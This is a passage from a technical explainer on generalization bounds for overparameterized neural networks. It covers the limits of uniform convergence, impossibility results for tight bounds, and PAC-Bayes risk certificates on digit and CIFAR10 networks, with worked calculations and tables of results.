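|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 | correct |
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 | almost always correct |
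| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 | wrong |

If we reverse the noise in every training example, the classifier misclassifies all of the reversed examples. These errors hardly affect its risk, because a new example almost never falls near a reversed training example. But the normal distribution is symmetric around zero, so the reversed data set is as probable as the original, and a uniform convergence bound must account for it.

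A two-sided uniform convergence bound must exceed the absolute difference between risk and error on the sample for every classifier in the class and every sample, apart from a discarded set of samples with total probability δ. To make the bound as tight as possible, Nagarajan and Kolter allowed any choice of which samples to discard and restricted the class to the classifiers that gradient descent returns on the remaining samples. Nearly all of these classifiers have a risk below a small ε.

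This still isn't enough. Samples come in pairs, each the reversal of the other, and the classifier trained on one member of a pair gets the other member entirely wrong. Discarding one member of almost every pair would avoid this, but that is about half of all samples. The theorem assumes that δ is at most 1/4, so at least one pair must keep both members. The classifier trained on one of them has risk at most ε but 100% error on the other, so the bound must be at least 1 − ε. With D = 1,000n, the classifier errs on about one in 25,000 examples, yet the bound must be more than 99.99%. In general, the theorem requires D to exceed n by a factor that grows with the logarithms of n/δ and 1/ε.

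Giving each classifier its own bound doesn't help, because each classifier has its own reversed sample. The theorem therefore covers norm bounds too. The length of the weight vector grows with the amount of data, as it does in Nagarajan and Kolter's digit networks. Here it grows as √n while the margin stays about the same, so a standard norm bound never shrinks.

Nagarajan and Kolter also looked for the same effect in a neural network. They placed two classes on concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on n points, for n between 4,000 and 65,000. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again produces a data set as probable as the original. The network misclassified all of these points, even with about 60,000 of them. They showed this by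 experiment rather than proof, but the rest of the argument carries over. They conjecture that SGD generally finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale, which keeps the risk low, but have many tiny irregularities near the training points, which makes uniform convergence fail.

### One-sided bounds and surrogates

The theorem depends heavily on the bound being two-sided. Bartlett and Long (2021), in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*, object that a guarantee of accuracy only has to exclude models with a low training error and a high risk. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the classifier instead has a low risk and a high error on one particular sample. A one-sided bound can still be tight in this example, because every classifier in the reduced class has a risk of at most ε, so none can have a risk more than ε above its training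 error.

This one-sided bound is circular, however, because we have to know that all the classifiers are accurate before we can state it. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover purely one-sided bounds, but argue that existing techniques control both sides and are hard to make one-sided. They also prove that PAC-Bayes bounds, which people usually state as one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

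Dziugaite and Roy nevertheless got a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for a digit network. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest this was possible because randomizing or compressing a network may suppress the irregular part of what it learned. In their linear example, this can be done by hand by setting the noise weights to zero. The resulting classifier has few parameters, a low risk and a good uniform convergence bound. But that bound covers the modified classifier, and their theorem implies that uniform convergence cannot extend it to the original one.

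Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, took this obstacle as their starting point. They compare the learned model h with a surrogate Q, a related model that depends less closely on the training data, and split the expected generalization gap of h into three parts:

[risk(h) − risk(Q)] + [risk(Q) − training error(Q)] + [training error(Q) − training error(h)].

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle part, which doesn't involve h, and other methods can handle the rest.

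A clear example uses inputs made of bits, with a label that depends on whether zeros or ones are in the majority. The learner labels every input correctly except the exact opposites of its training inputs, which have every bit flipped. With 1,000 training examples of 100 bits each, its risk is at most 1,000/2^100, which is practically zero. Two-sided uniform convergence still fails, because the learner would get all of those same examples wrong if it had trained on their opposites instead.

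Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by discarding the first k bits of each training example and redrawing them at random for every prediction. The surrogate has the same expected risk as the learner, but its errors fall on random points instead of on one fixed set of opposites, so its error on the opposite data set is tiny. Discarding 10 of the 100 bits leaves their bound above 100%, but discarding 20 lowers it to about 1.4%.

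Negrea and colleagues treat linear regression in the same way. If there are more inputs than examples, a linear predictor can fit noisy labels exactly and sometimes still predict well. They prove that uniform convergence fails here too. For any class that contains the learned predictor with probability above 2/3, the two-sided bound cannot settle at or below 1.5 times the lowest achievable risk. Their surrogate is the predictor learned from the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Uniform convergence holds for this surrogate under conditions on the covariance of the inputs (how strongly they vary, and vary together). They show that, under those conditions, the learned predictor's expected risk approaches the lowest achievable value. Other theorists later reached the same result by applying uniform convergence only to predictors with nearly zero training error, again using the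 covariance.

These results are a good defence of uniform convergence as part of an explanation, but they do not produce certificates we can compute for a trained network. This is because removing label noise requires knowing the noise, and redrawing forgotten bits with correct labels requires knowing the rule the learner was supposed to discover.

### Bounds that depend only on the learned model

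Bartlett and Long's theorem applies to upper bounds on the risk, whatever the method of proof. It deals with the kind of linear regression that Negrea and colleagues studied. When many weight vectors fit the training data exactly, the least-norm interpolant is the predictor with the shortest one. Its excess risk is the amount by which its expected squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Under suitable conditions on the covariance, the excess risk goes to zero as the data grow, even though the predictor has fitted all the noise. This is known as benign overfitting.

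Suppose a bound on the excess risk is computed from the learned predictor, the sample size n and the confidence parameter δ. Suppose also that it is valid for every distribution whose tails are no heavier than a standard normal's, and that doubling n never raises it by more than a fixed factor. Bartlett and Long prove that there are then well-behaved distributions for which the excess risk is at most a constant times 1/√n with probability 1 − δ, but the bound exceeds a fixed positive constant with probability at least 1/2. This happens for most sample sizes, and for nearly all of them when δ is very small.

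The proof compares two populations that produce the same learned predictors. In the continuous population, inputs never repeat, and the excess risk of the least-norm interpolant goes to zero. The finite population contains only 2n inputs, sampled from the continuous distribution, and each input gets a new noisy label every time it is drawn. About 1.39n draws from the finite population contain roughly n different inputs, or half the population.

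Overfitting is harmful in the finite population because the training inputs come up again. About 35% of the population appears in the sample exactly once, and on each of these inputs the interpolant reproduces the noisy training label. When the input comes up again, its label has new noise, so the interpolant's expected squared error is twice the noise variance, compared with the noise variance itself for the best predictor. The excess risk is therefore at least about 35% of the noise variance, however large n is.

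The learned predictor contains no trace of this difference. If an input appears several times in the training sample, the least-norm interpolant depends only on the average of its labels, so one can merge the repeats without changing the result. Bartlett and Long average the noise in the continuous population's labels in the same way and let the sample sizes vary randomly. The merged samples from the finite population and the ordinary samples from the continuous one then have exactly the same distribution, and so do the predictors. A valid bound must usually be above a constant for the finite population, so it must usually be above that constant for the continuous one as well, where the excess risk is vanishing. (The condition about doubling n is there because the finite population needs 1.39n draws to produce n different inputs.)

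This argument does not apply to a bound that also uses the covariance of the inputs. It may not apply to one that uses the training data either, since the repeated inputs are easy to see in a sample from the finite population. The theorem also covers only one method of linear regression, and its proof relies on noisy labels and uses a different distribution for each sample size. Bartlett and Long say that changing the distribution with the sample size may or may not be necessary.

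### Bounds that also use the training data

Gastpar and colleagues allowed the bound to depend on the complete training set as well as the learned model. They framed the question in terms of estimates. A class of classifiers is estimable with accuracy ε if there is a formula E(h, S), computed from a classifier h and a training set S, such that

|E(h, S) − risk(h)| < ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, where h is the classifier that training on S returns. This has to hold for every learning algorithm and for every distribution that some classifier in the class labels perfectly. An estimate of this kind is equivalent to a tight bound, because adding ε to it gives an upper limit that exceeds the risk by less than 2ε.

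They prove that if the class has VC dimension d and there are n ≤ d/2 training examples, no formula is accurate to better than about (d − n)/(4d) with a failure probability much below one half. This limit is 12.5 percentage points at n = d/2 and rises towards 25 points as d grows with n fixed. For Dziugaite and Roy's smallest digit network, with 55,000 training images and a VC dimension of perhaps 471,000, the limit is about 22 points.

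The proof starts from d points that the class shatters. The true labelling is drawn at random from the 2^d possible ones, and the training data are the labels of n randomly chosen points. One learning algorithm returns the same labelling whatever the data, and this labelling happens to be the true one, so its risk is zero. Another algorithm returns a random labelling that agrees with the training data. Its labels for the unseen points are guesses, and about half of them are wrong, which is at least a quarter of all points when n = d/2.

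In both cases, the formula receives a training set and a labelling that fits it. Every labelling that fits the data is equally likely to be the lucky one or the guessed one, so each combination of training set and labelling has the same probability in both cases. The formula must therefore give the same answers in both, although the risk is 0% in one case and at least about 25% in the other, and no number is within 12.5 points of both risks.

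The d points could be a small collection of ordinary photographs, which is why Gastpar and colleagues stress that this setting is not bizarre. But almost all of the 2^d ways to label those points have no pattern. When they report that every formula fails on about half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution, most of the combinations they count therefore involve tasks like Zhang and colleagues' random labels.

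One of their smaller examples involves no random labelling. The inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and a flat boundary through the centre separates the two classes. The learner returns this exact boundary whenever it fits the data, so its training error and risk are both zero. But some training points lie very close to the boundary, so the smallest margin is tiny and a margin bound is high. The bound is valid but loose, and it would be equally high for a learner that separated the same points with a wrong boundary and an equally small margin.

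They read the theorem as covering VC, Rademacher, norm and margin bounds, as well as PAC-Bayes bounds with a prior fixed in advance. They add that other researchers may reasonably disagree about which published bounds it covers.

### Learning well and being estimable

The lucky algorithm in this proof would be easy to assess if one knew that it ignored its data. Gastpar and colleagues therefore allowed the estimate to depend on a complete description of the learning algorithm. They found a trade-off between accuracy and estimability.

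The proof applies when there are too few examples for any algorithm to learn every target in some collection. A learner that does well on some of the targets must then do badly on others. If targets of both kinds often produce the same training data, nobody can tell from the data which kind the target is. When the learner's error is ε on the targets it learns well and at least α on the others, any estimate of its error is off by at least (α − ε)/2 with a probability that depends on how often the two kinds of target produce the same training data. Lowering ε raises this minimum, even though it makes the learner more accurate.

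A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset of its input are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the target is a parity function and all inputs are equally likely, a learner that always returns a parity function therefore has a risk of either 0% or 50%.

If inputs have three bits and the two training examples are 110 and 011, both with label 1, then exactly two parity functions fit them. One outputs bit 2, and the other outputs the parity of bits 1 and 3.

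| Input | Bit 2 | Parity of bits 1 and 3 | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 011 (training) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 110 (training) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | no |

Suppose the learner returns a function that ignores bit 1 whenever such a function fits the training data, and here it returns bit 2. This function makes no errors if the target is bit 2, but it is wrong on half of all inputs if the target is the parity of bits 1 and 3. The training data, the learner and the learned function are the same in both cases, so any error estimate based on them must be the same too. Such an estimate is off by at least 25 percentage points in at least one case, and an estimate of 25% is off by that much in both.

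The published proof uses the same reasoning for n examples and any number of input bits greater than n. It considers targets that use only the first n + 1 bits. With a probability above 0.57, no training input's label can be worked out from the other examples. Given that, there is a more than one-half chance that the data don't determine whether the target uses bit 1. Exactly two of these functions then fit the data, one that uses bit 1 and one that ignores it. In half of these cases, the target is the function the learner didn't return. The estimate therefore fails with a probability of at least 0.57 × 0.5 × 0.5, or just over 14%.

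The problem gets worse with more classes. For an analogous task with 11 classes, the learner's risk is either 0% or about 91%, and any estimate of it has a more than 40% chance of being off by at least 45 points. Flipping a coin to choose between the two values would do almost as well as the best estimate.

An inaccurate learner may also lack a tight bound. Gastpar and colleagues note that reversing every prediction of a two-class learner that is accurate but not estimable produces an inaccurate learner whose risk is just as hard to estimate.

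They describe their theorems as more general than the two earlier results, which they say apply only to bounds based on uniform convergence. That is correct for Nagarajan and Kolter, but Bartlett and Long explicitly cover bounds proved by any method, as long as the bounds depend only on the predictor, the sample size and δ. The actual advance is to let the estimate also use the training data and the algorithm. In exchange, the theorem concerns a collection of targets and does not identify one for which every bound must be loose.

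### Where a tight bound remains possible

These theorems rule out a bound that is tight for every distribution, but they don't imply that a particular bound is loose for a particular network trained on real photographs. In the parity example, someone who knows that bit 1 is irrelevant can certify a risk of 0% once the training data are consistent with only one function that ignores it, and this bound would be perfectly tight. The knowledge about bit 1 has to come from somewhere other than the training data.

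Gastpar and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterized models state either the distributions for which it is supposed to be tight or an assumption about what the algorithm cannot learn. They use Dziugaite and Roy's bound as an example. It is valid for any distribution, but its low value on handwritten digits depends on unstated facts about digits and SGD. One such fact might be that SGD finds weights close to their starting values, in a region where small changes to the weights barely affect the training error. Gastpar and colleagues also report the objection that people can simply compute a bound for their model and compare it with the test error. This objection seems right for someone assessing a single model, who doesn't need a bound that is tight everywhere.

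None of the three results rules out a tight bound from held-out data. In the parity example, ten fresh examples are nearly enough to tell whether the learned function is correct, because a wrong parity function labels all ten correctly with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers learners that fit all the examples they receive, because a learner that sets ten aside is a different algorithm with slightly less training data. In Bartlett and Long's example with two populations, fresh examples from the finite one would likewise reveal its higher risk, which can't be detected from the learned predictor alone.

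A later paper by the same group, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), extends the parity argument to any class with a large VC dimension d. If there are at most √d/10 training examples, the class contains a set of functions for which a similar argument works. For any learner that returns a function from this set whenever one fits, every estimate is off by at least 25 points with a probability of at least 1/6, averaged over a suitable collection of distributions. For a VC dimension of 471,000, the limit is 68 examples, so the theorem does not apply to the digit network with its 55,000 images.

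The 2025 paper also shows that a tight bound exists if removing several training examples hardly changes a learner's loss on the distributions in question. This stability helps because one can train without some of the examples, measure the error on them, and use the result to estimate the error of the model trained on everything. The parity learner is unstable in this sense, because a single missing example can change its risk from 0% to 50%.

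Gastpar and colleagues also relate the existence of a tight bound to the conditional variance of the loss, which is how much the learner's risk still varies across the possible distributions once the training data are known. If the training data nearly determine the risk, a tight estimate is possible. In the three-bit example, the risk is 0% or 50% with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 25 points even for someone who knows the data and the algorithm. This variance depends on which distributions one considers possible, so it cannot be measured from a training set alone. Gastpar and colleagues leave open what happens when the sample size lies between √d and d, and whether a single quantity is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound.

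## PAC-Bayes bounds for trained networks and what they cost in accuracy

PAC-Bayes bounds can use the kind of advance knowledge that the parity example needed. Before seeing the data, one chooses a probability distribution over networks, called a prior. The bound is low if training ends close to this prior. Dziugaite and Roy obtained bounds of 16% to 22%. Researchers have since proved bounds below 2% for digit-recognition networks with about 1% test error, mainly by using better priors. When the prior is chosen without data, the bounds are still much higher, and lowering them usually makes the network less accurate.

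### The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomized network. Training returns a distribution Q over weight settings, called the posterior, and the network draws fresh weights from Q for each prediction. Its risk and training error are averages over the weights drawn from Q. Despite the names, the posterior need not follow from the prior by Bayes's rule. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) describes the prior as a reference distribution and the posterior as unrestricted.

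Langford and Seeger proved the central theorem in 2001, and Maurer sharpened it in 2004. Fix a prior P and a confidence parameter δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n examples, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(training error of Q, risk of Q) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The lower-case kl on the left is the same distance between two error rates used in the test set bound. The upper-case KL on the right compares two distributions over networks. It is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, so it is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on networks that are unlikely under P. The logarithm after it accounts for the confidence level and is usually tiny compared with the KL. With 55,000 examples and δ = 0.025, the logarithm is 9.8.

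If the posterior after training equals the prior, the KL term is zero and the theorem is nearly the test set bound, with ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). Any other posterior has a positive KL divergence from the prior, which loosens the bound. Because the inequality holds for all posteriors at once, one can choose the posterior with the lowest bound after seeing the data.

The proof first fixes a network w independently of the data. The average of e^(n · kl(training error of w, risk of w)) over draws of the data is then at most 2√n. Averaging over the prior P preserves this bound, so by Markov's inequality the prior average exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. For any function f, the average under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. Taking f to be n times the kl between each network's training error and its risk gives the theorem, because the kl between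 the average training error and the average risk is at most the average kl.

If a prior gives a single network h a positive probability P(h), a posterior consisting of h alone has a KL divergence from the prior of ln(1/P(h)), the same term as in the union bound with unequal shares. But the usual prior for a neural network is a normal distribution over real-valued weights, which gives every individual weight setting a probability of zero. As *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (2026) points out, a single model then generally has an infinite KL divergence, which is why researchers certify a randomized one.

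When the prior and the posterior are both normal and treat the weights as independent, KL is a sum with one term per weight. If the prior for a weight has mean μ₀ and variance b₀, and the posterior has mean μ₁ and variance b₁, the term is

½ · [ (μ₁ − μ₀)²/b₀ + b₁/b₀ − 1 + ln(b₀/b₁) ].

For each weight with a Gaussian prior and posterior, moving the posterior mean one prior standard deviation from the prior mean adds 0.5 nats to the KL divergence. Narrowing the posterior standard deviation to a tenth of the prior's adds 1.8 nats, so a network whose accuracy depends on precise weights has a large KL divergence even if those weights lie near the prior's centre.

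### Working out a 16.1% certificate

The digit network with 471,000 parameters and a single hidden layer of 600 units had a test error of 1.8% after ordinary training. To get a certificate, Dziugaite and Roy placed a normal distribution around the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight. They then adjusted the means and variances with 200,000 steps of gradient descent on an approximation of the bound. The prior was a normal distribution centred on the random weights where the original training started.

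The resulting posterior had a KL of 5,144. Dziugaite and Roy used a slightly older version of the theorem and chose the prior's variance after seeing the data, from a grid of values that each received a share of δ. If that variance stayed near its initial setting, these two choices add about 27 to the numerator, which makes the right-hand side 5,171/54,999, or 0.094.

The training error of the randomized network is an average over infinitely many weight settings, so nobody can compute it exactly. Dziugaite and Roy sampled 150,000 settings and used a Chernoff bound to get an upper limit of 2.8% on that error. This limit has a 1% chance of being wrong, in addition to the 2.5% chance that the PAC-Bayes bound fails, so the final certificate holds with 96.5% confidence.

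The certificate is the largest risk p for which kl(0.028, p) is at most 0.094. There is no simple formula for p, but kl rises steadily as p moves up from 0.028, so a computer finds the answer in a few steps. At p = 0.161,

0.028 · ln(0.028/0.161) + 0.972 · ln(0.972/0.839) = −0.049 + 0.143 = 0.094,

which gives the published 16.1%. With the same KL and no training errors at all, the certificate would have been 9.0%. The 2.8 points of training error therefore add about seven points to it.

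Many researchers replace the exact inversion with an explicit upper bound because it makes gradient descent easier. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) compares several such formulas and proposes new ones. The main formulas give the following results for this network, where q is the training error and K is the right-hand side of the theorem.

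| Method | Formula | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inversion | none | 16.1% |
| New formula of García-Pérez and colleagues | q + K + √(2qK) | 19.5% |
| Quadratic | (√(q + K/2) + √(K/2))² | 24.1% |
| Classic | q + √(K/2) | 24.5% |

The choice of formula hardly matters for computing the final bound, since one can always invert the theorem exactly after training. It matters more during training, because it determines how strongly gradient descent pulls the posterior towards the prior.

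### The certified network and the original one

The 16.1% certificate applies only to the randomized network, which had a test error of 3.4%. The original network had a test error of 1.8% but has no certificate. Its weights lie well within the region that the posterior covers, but the theorem bounds only the average risk over that region, and individual networks there can have a much higher risk than the average.

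A majority vote over many draws from the posterior Q does inherit a guarantee. It can be wrong on an example only if at least half of Q is wrong on it, so its risk is at most twice that of the randomized network. Here that gives a bound of 32.2%, which is valid but not very useful. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* gets a better result for controllers with a quadratic cost, where one can calculate the difference between the average cost and the cost of the average controller. A neural network's classification error doesn't have such a simple form.

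Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also tested the network whose weights are the posterior means. It was usually more accurate than the randomized network on handwritten digits, sometimes with half the error. People deploying a single fixed network would probably prefer it, but the certificate does not cover it.

### Larger networks and random labels

The complexity term in a PAC-Bayes bound depends on how far training moved the weights, so it can stay moderate as the network grows. Dziugaite and Roy computed these bounds for six architectures trained on true labels and one trained on random labels.

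| Hidden layers | Parameters | KL | Test error, randomized network | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 2 of 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 of 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 3 of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | above 100% |

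The largest network has seven times as many parameters as the smallest, but its KL is only about 1.5 times as high. A KL of 5,144 over 471,000 weights averages 0.011 per weight, equivalent to moving each mean by about 15% of the prior's standard deviation. Most weights must therefore have stayed very close to the prior in both mean and spread.

The network trained on random labels had a KL 39 times as high as that of the same-shaped network trained on true labels. The published bound of 135% for the random-label network is the term √(K/2) alone. Exact inversion, which can never exceed 100%, gives a bound of about 98.9%, still far above the error rate of guessing.

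Part of the KL term for the network trained on true labels may arise because different weights can represent the same function. Reordering the 600 hidden units leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but each order counts as a different point in weight space when KL is computed. If the prior favours no order, counting all orders as one could lower KL by at most ln(600!), or about 3,240. Dziugaite and Roy considered this calculation infeasible. They instead centred the prior on the random starting weights, since training probably keeps most units in the roles that those weights gave them. This led to much better bounds than a prior centred on zero.

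### Why a lower certificate costs accuracy

Before training, the posterior equals the prior, so the KL divergence between them is zero, but the network guesses at random. Fitting the data requires moving the posterior's means and, for many weights, narrowing its spread, and both increase the KL divergence. Minimizing the bound means stopping when a further reduction in training error would be outweighed by the increase in the KL term.

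In the worked example, near the 16.1% solution, an extra percentage point of training error raises the certificate by about 1.9 points, and an extra 550 units of KL raise it by about one point. Accepting another point of training error therefore lowers the certificate if it reduces KL by more than about 1,040. Dziugaite and Roy's optimization made a similar trade when it raised the training error from 0.1% to 2.8%. Because the bound divides KL by n, this threshold would rise to about 10,400 with 550,000 images, and the posterior could fit the data much more closely.

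In *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, Dziugaite and Roy (2018) trained networks on all ten digits with Langevin dynamics, a version of SGD that adds random noise to each step. In the long run, this method draws weights with probability proportional to e^(−τ · training loss). The setting τ controls the trade-off between accuracy and the tightness of the bound. As τ increases, the posterior narrows from a wide spread of weights to those that fit the training data best.

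| τ | Test error | Certificate | Certificate from an earlier bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 7% | 35% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 65% | 100% |

At τ = 300,000 the new bound also reached 100%. The certificate tripled as the test error fell from 12% to 6%, and it rose by 30 percentage points over the last one-point drop in test error. The least accurate network had the lowest certificate, so selecting a network by lowest certificate would have selected that one.

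The earlier bound, by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor, replaces KL with an upper limit that depends only on τ and the number of examples. The bound must therefore also hold for random labels, which the network begins to memorize at high τ. Keeping KL itself avoids this problem, but KL is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and Dziugaite and Roy say their estimate gets very loose when τ is large. The steep rise in the table may therefore partly reflect a poor estimate of KL.

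### Four training objectives on handwritten digits

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues wanted certificates close to the test error of a network that people would use in practice. They trained a small four-layer convolutional network on 60,000 digit images using three objectives, called classic, quadratic and lambda, each based on a different approximation of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. In the lambda objective, training optimizes the weight on the KL term along with the posterior. The researchers compared these objectives with Bayes-by-Backprop, an earlier method that multiplies the KL term by a small factor chosen by trial and error.

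Training used a smooth substitute for the error rate, since the error rate gives gradient descent no direction to follow. All certificates were computed afterwards by exact inversion. This first set of experiments uses a data-free prior, centred on a set of random starting weights. The network with those weights misclassifies 94.8% of the test images.

| Objective | KL/n | Test error, randomized network | Test error, mean weights | Certificate |
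|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 0.062 | 8.7% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Quadratic | 0.104 | 5.1% | 2.6% | 21.7% |
| Lambda | 0.126 | 4.0% | 2.1% | 22.0% |
| Bayes-by-Backprop | 0.395 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 36.5% |

Ordinary training of the same architecture gave a test error of 0.92%, with no certificate. Bayes-by-Backprop had a test error close to that, but its certificate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than the quadratic objective's. Its training error was only 1.2%, so almost all of its certificate comes from a KL divergence of about 23,700.

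The classic objective gave both a higher test error and a higher certificate than the quadratic one, so a less accurate network does not always have a lower certificate. The classic formula gives the KL term too much weight when errors are rare, which keeps the posterior closer to the prior than the exact bound would justify. Between two good objectives, choosing the quadratic over lambda lowers the certificate by 0.4 points but raises the test error by 1.2 points.

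### Priors learned from part of the data

A prior chosen without the data is unlikely to put much weight on good networks. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, worked out how much weight a low certificate requires. They prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the lowest certificate achievable with a given prior depends only on the distribution of training errors among networks drawn from it. The architecture and the number of weights affect the lowest certificate only through that distribution.

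Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate that, for a certificate of 1.5% from 60,000 examples, the prior must give networks with a training error below 1.65% a total probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹². A program that labels digits at random has a chance below 10^(−50,000) of doing so well. Their figure is for a bound by Catoni, which is loose at low error rates for the same reason as the classic formula, and they acknowledge that tighter bounds place weaker requirements on the prior. Under the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem, a probability of about 10^(−390) on networks without any training errors would be enough. Random labelling falls far short of even this weaker requirement, so a prior that supports a low certificate must already favour accurate networks.

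One usually learns such a prior from some of the data. The theorem requires only that the prior be independent of the examples used to compute the bound, so one can split the data, train a network on one part, centre the prior on that network's weights, and evaluate the bound on the other part. This makes n in the bound smaller, because only the second part counts towards it. The posterior may still learn from both parts.

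Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior on half of the 60,000 digits and computed the certificate from the other 30,000. With the quadratic objective, the convolutional network then had a test error of 1.04% and a certificate of 1.55%, compared with 5.1% and 21.7% for the data-free prior. Ordinary training gave a test error of 0.92%, a difference of 12 images out of 10,000, which is too few to establish that the certified network is less accurate. A fully connected network also improved, with its test error falling from 9.2% to 2.0% and its certificate from 31.6% to 2.8%.

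Almost all of the learning now happens in the prior, which is why the conflict between accuracy and tightness seems to disappear. The network at the centre of the learned prior already had a test error of 1.04% before posterior training began. The posterior then hardly moved, so KL/n ended at about 0.0001, a thousandth of its value with the data-free prior, and added almost nothing to the bound. A plain test on the second half of the data might have done as well.

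Their certificates are also slightly too low, because they chose the training settings that gave the lowest certificate and the published figures appear to omit the correction for this choice. Correcting for a thousand combinations of settings would raise 1.55% to about 1.7%.

Dziugaite and Roy's 2018 experiment had tried to avoid the split by learning the prior from all the data. They relied on differential privacy, a condition under which replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A prior chosen this way can reflect the general distribution but very little about individual examples. They proved that the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem still holds for it, with 4√n in place of 2√n and an additional charge of

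ε²/2 + ε · √(ln(4/δ)/2n).

In their digit experiment, accounting for privacy raised the bound by only about one percentage point. However, Langevin dynamics satisfies the privacy condition only in the limit of infinitely many steps, and they assumed that their runs had come close enough. They never saw a test error above the bound, but that does not prove the bounds valid. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues preferred to split the data, partly because splitting needs no such assumption.

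### Weakening the KL penalty

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also tested the tradeoff directly by reducing the weight of the KL term during training. The certificate still included the full KL term, so it remained valid. The paper's text gives the reduced weight as 0.0001 and the results caption gives it as 0.001, but either value nearly removes the penalty from training. The table shows the results for the convolutional digit network, with the randomized network's test error first and its certificate second.

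| Prior | Objective | Full penalty | Weakened penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free | Classic | 8.69%, 22.77% | 3.43%, 28.46% |
| Data-free | Quadratic | 5.13%, 21.65% | 3.05%, 28.24% |
| Data-free | Lambda | 3.97%, 22.02% | 2.22%, 32.41% |
| Learned | Quadratic | 1.04%, 1.55% | 1.01%, 2.96% |
| Learned | Lambda | 1.06%, 1.86% | 0.92%, 3.54% |

In every row the test error fell and the certificate rose. With the data-free prior, the quadratic objective's accuracy rose by two points and its certificate by 6.6 points. With the learned prior, there was little accuracy left to gain. The lambda objective matched the 0.92% test error of ordinary training, but the improvement amounts to 14 test images, and the certificate nearly doubled.

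These figures measure the loss of accuracy better than a comparison between papers would, because the architecture, data and prior are the same in each row. They also show that the penalty is useful when the prior is good. Someone who needs a certificate would probably give up 0.1 points of accuracy to lower it from 3.5% to 1.9%.

### Colour photographs

CIFAR10 is harder than digit recognition, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used only learned priors for it. Their largest network had 15 layers and about 13 million parameters. They trained the prior on 70% of the 50,000 photographs and used the remaining 15,000 to compute the bound.

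| Objective | Test error, randomized network | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| Quadratic | 14.6% | 18.1% |
| Lambda | 14.4% | 21.2% |
| Bayes-by-Backprop | 14.1% | 55.7% |

Ordinary training also gave 14.1%. The differences in test error are small compared with the sampling error of about 0.35 points, so this table alone would be weak evidence of a conflict. But the experiments covered three networks, each with priors trained on 50% and 70% of the data, and in all six combinations the four objectives ranked in the same order, with higher certificates for those with lower test error.

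The classic objective gave the lowest certificates, although it had done poorly on digits. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that the classic formula is the tighter approximation when the risk is above 25%, but this can't explain the results for the 15-layer network, whose risk is around 15%. A more likely reason is that the classic formula penalizes KL most heavily and so keeps the posterior closest to the prior, which helps when the prior is already nearly as good as the final network but hurts when the prior guesses at random.

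For the 15-layer network trained with the quadratic objective, raising the prior's share of the data from 50% to 70% lowered the test error from 16.7% to 14.6% and the certificate from 21.7% to 18.1%. This left 10,000 fewer examples for computing the bound, but the better starting network more than made up for the loss.

### Recent work on the same exchange

García-Pérez and colleagues returned to data-free priors in 2025, arguing that learned priors turn hard tasks into an ordinary train-test split. They introduced new formulas and a way to follow the gradient of the exact bound without approximating it. On digits, their methods initially gave certificates of 33.5% and 35.6%, compared with 42.5% for the quadratic objective in the same setup. After they tuned the weight of the KL term for each objective, every objective gave 31.5%.

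This agrees with their theoretical argument that the formulas differ mainly in how they balance KL against training error, a difference that a single factor can correct. The certificate is also nearly the same as the one Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues published for a similar fully connected network. The prior still determines roughly where the optimum lies, even though better formulas make it easier to find.

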